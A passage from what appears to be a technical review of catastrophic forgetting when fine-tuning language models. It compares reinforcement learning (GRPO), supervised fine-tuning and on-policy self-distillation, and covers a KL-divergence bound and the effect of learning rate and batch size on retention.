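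The measure could fail because it uses prompts from the new task, while forgetting is a loss of performance on old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that uses the old prompts. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and responses have at most H tokens, the average reward on an old task can change by at most √(HD/2), where D is the average KL(old||new) per token on text from the old model. The bound is loose for long responses. With 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.001 per token, it allows the average reward to drop by 0.71.

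They also trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent image-reasoning tasks in sequence. With GRPO, accuracy averaged 59.3% when measured right after each task and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The drop was about half as large with reinforcement learning (10.8 points versus 22.5), but still substantial. Adding a KL penalty on the current task's prompts raised GRPO's final average to 52.2% for this model, but did not help consistently across model sizes.

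On-policy data does not guarantee retention either. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, using either GRPO or on-policy self-distillation. The model learned maths and science faster with self-distillation, but by the end its accuracy on tool use had fallen from 48.9% before any training to 9.9%. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original in every category.

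### Learning rate

Some of the forgetting attributed to SFT comes from its training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran several of the Llama experiments with a lower learning rate and smaller batches:

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings, gain / drop | SFT, new settings, gain / drop | GRPO, gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
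| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The new settings removed most of the forgetting, although GRPO still caused less forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues had tried Self-SFT with a lower learning rate, but it did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten epochs. The smaller batches may explain the difference, because they give the model more updates per epoch.

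Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with the on-policy self-distillation method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). After they tuned both methods for learning and retention together, both performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The self-distillation loss was forward KL at each token, so reverse KL cannot explain its advantage on the bar-exam questions.

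*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also measured forgetting in its distillation experiments. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of the direction of KL or the source of the training text. On Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less than those trained on their own text at the same learning rate. The direction of KL therefore had little effect on forgetting in these experiments compared with the learning rate.
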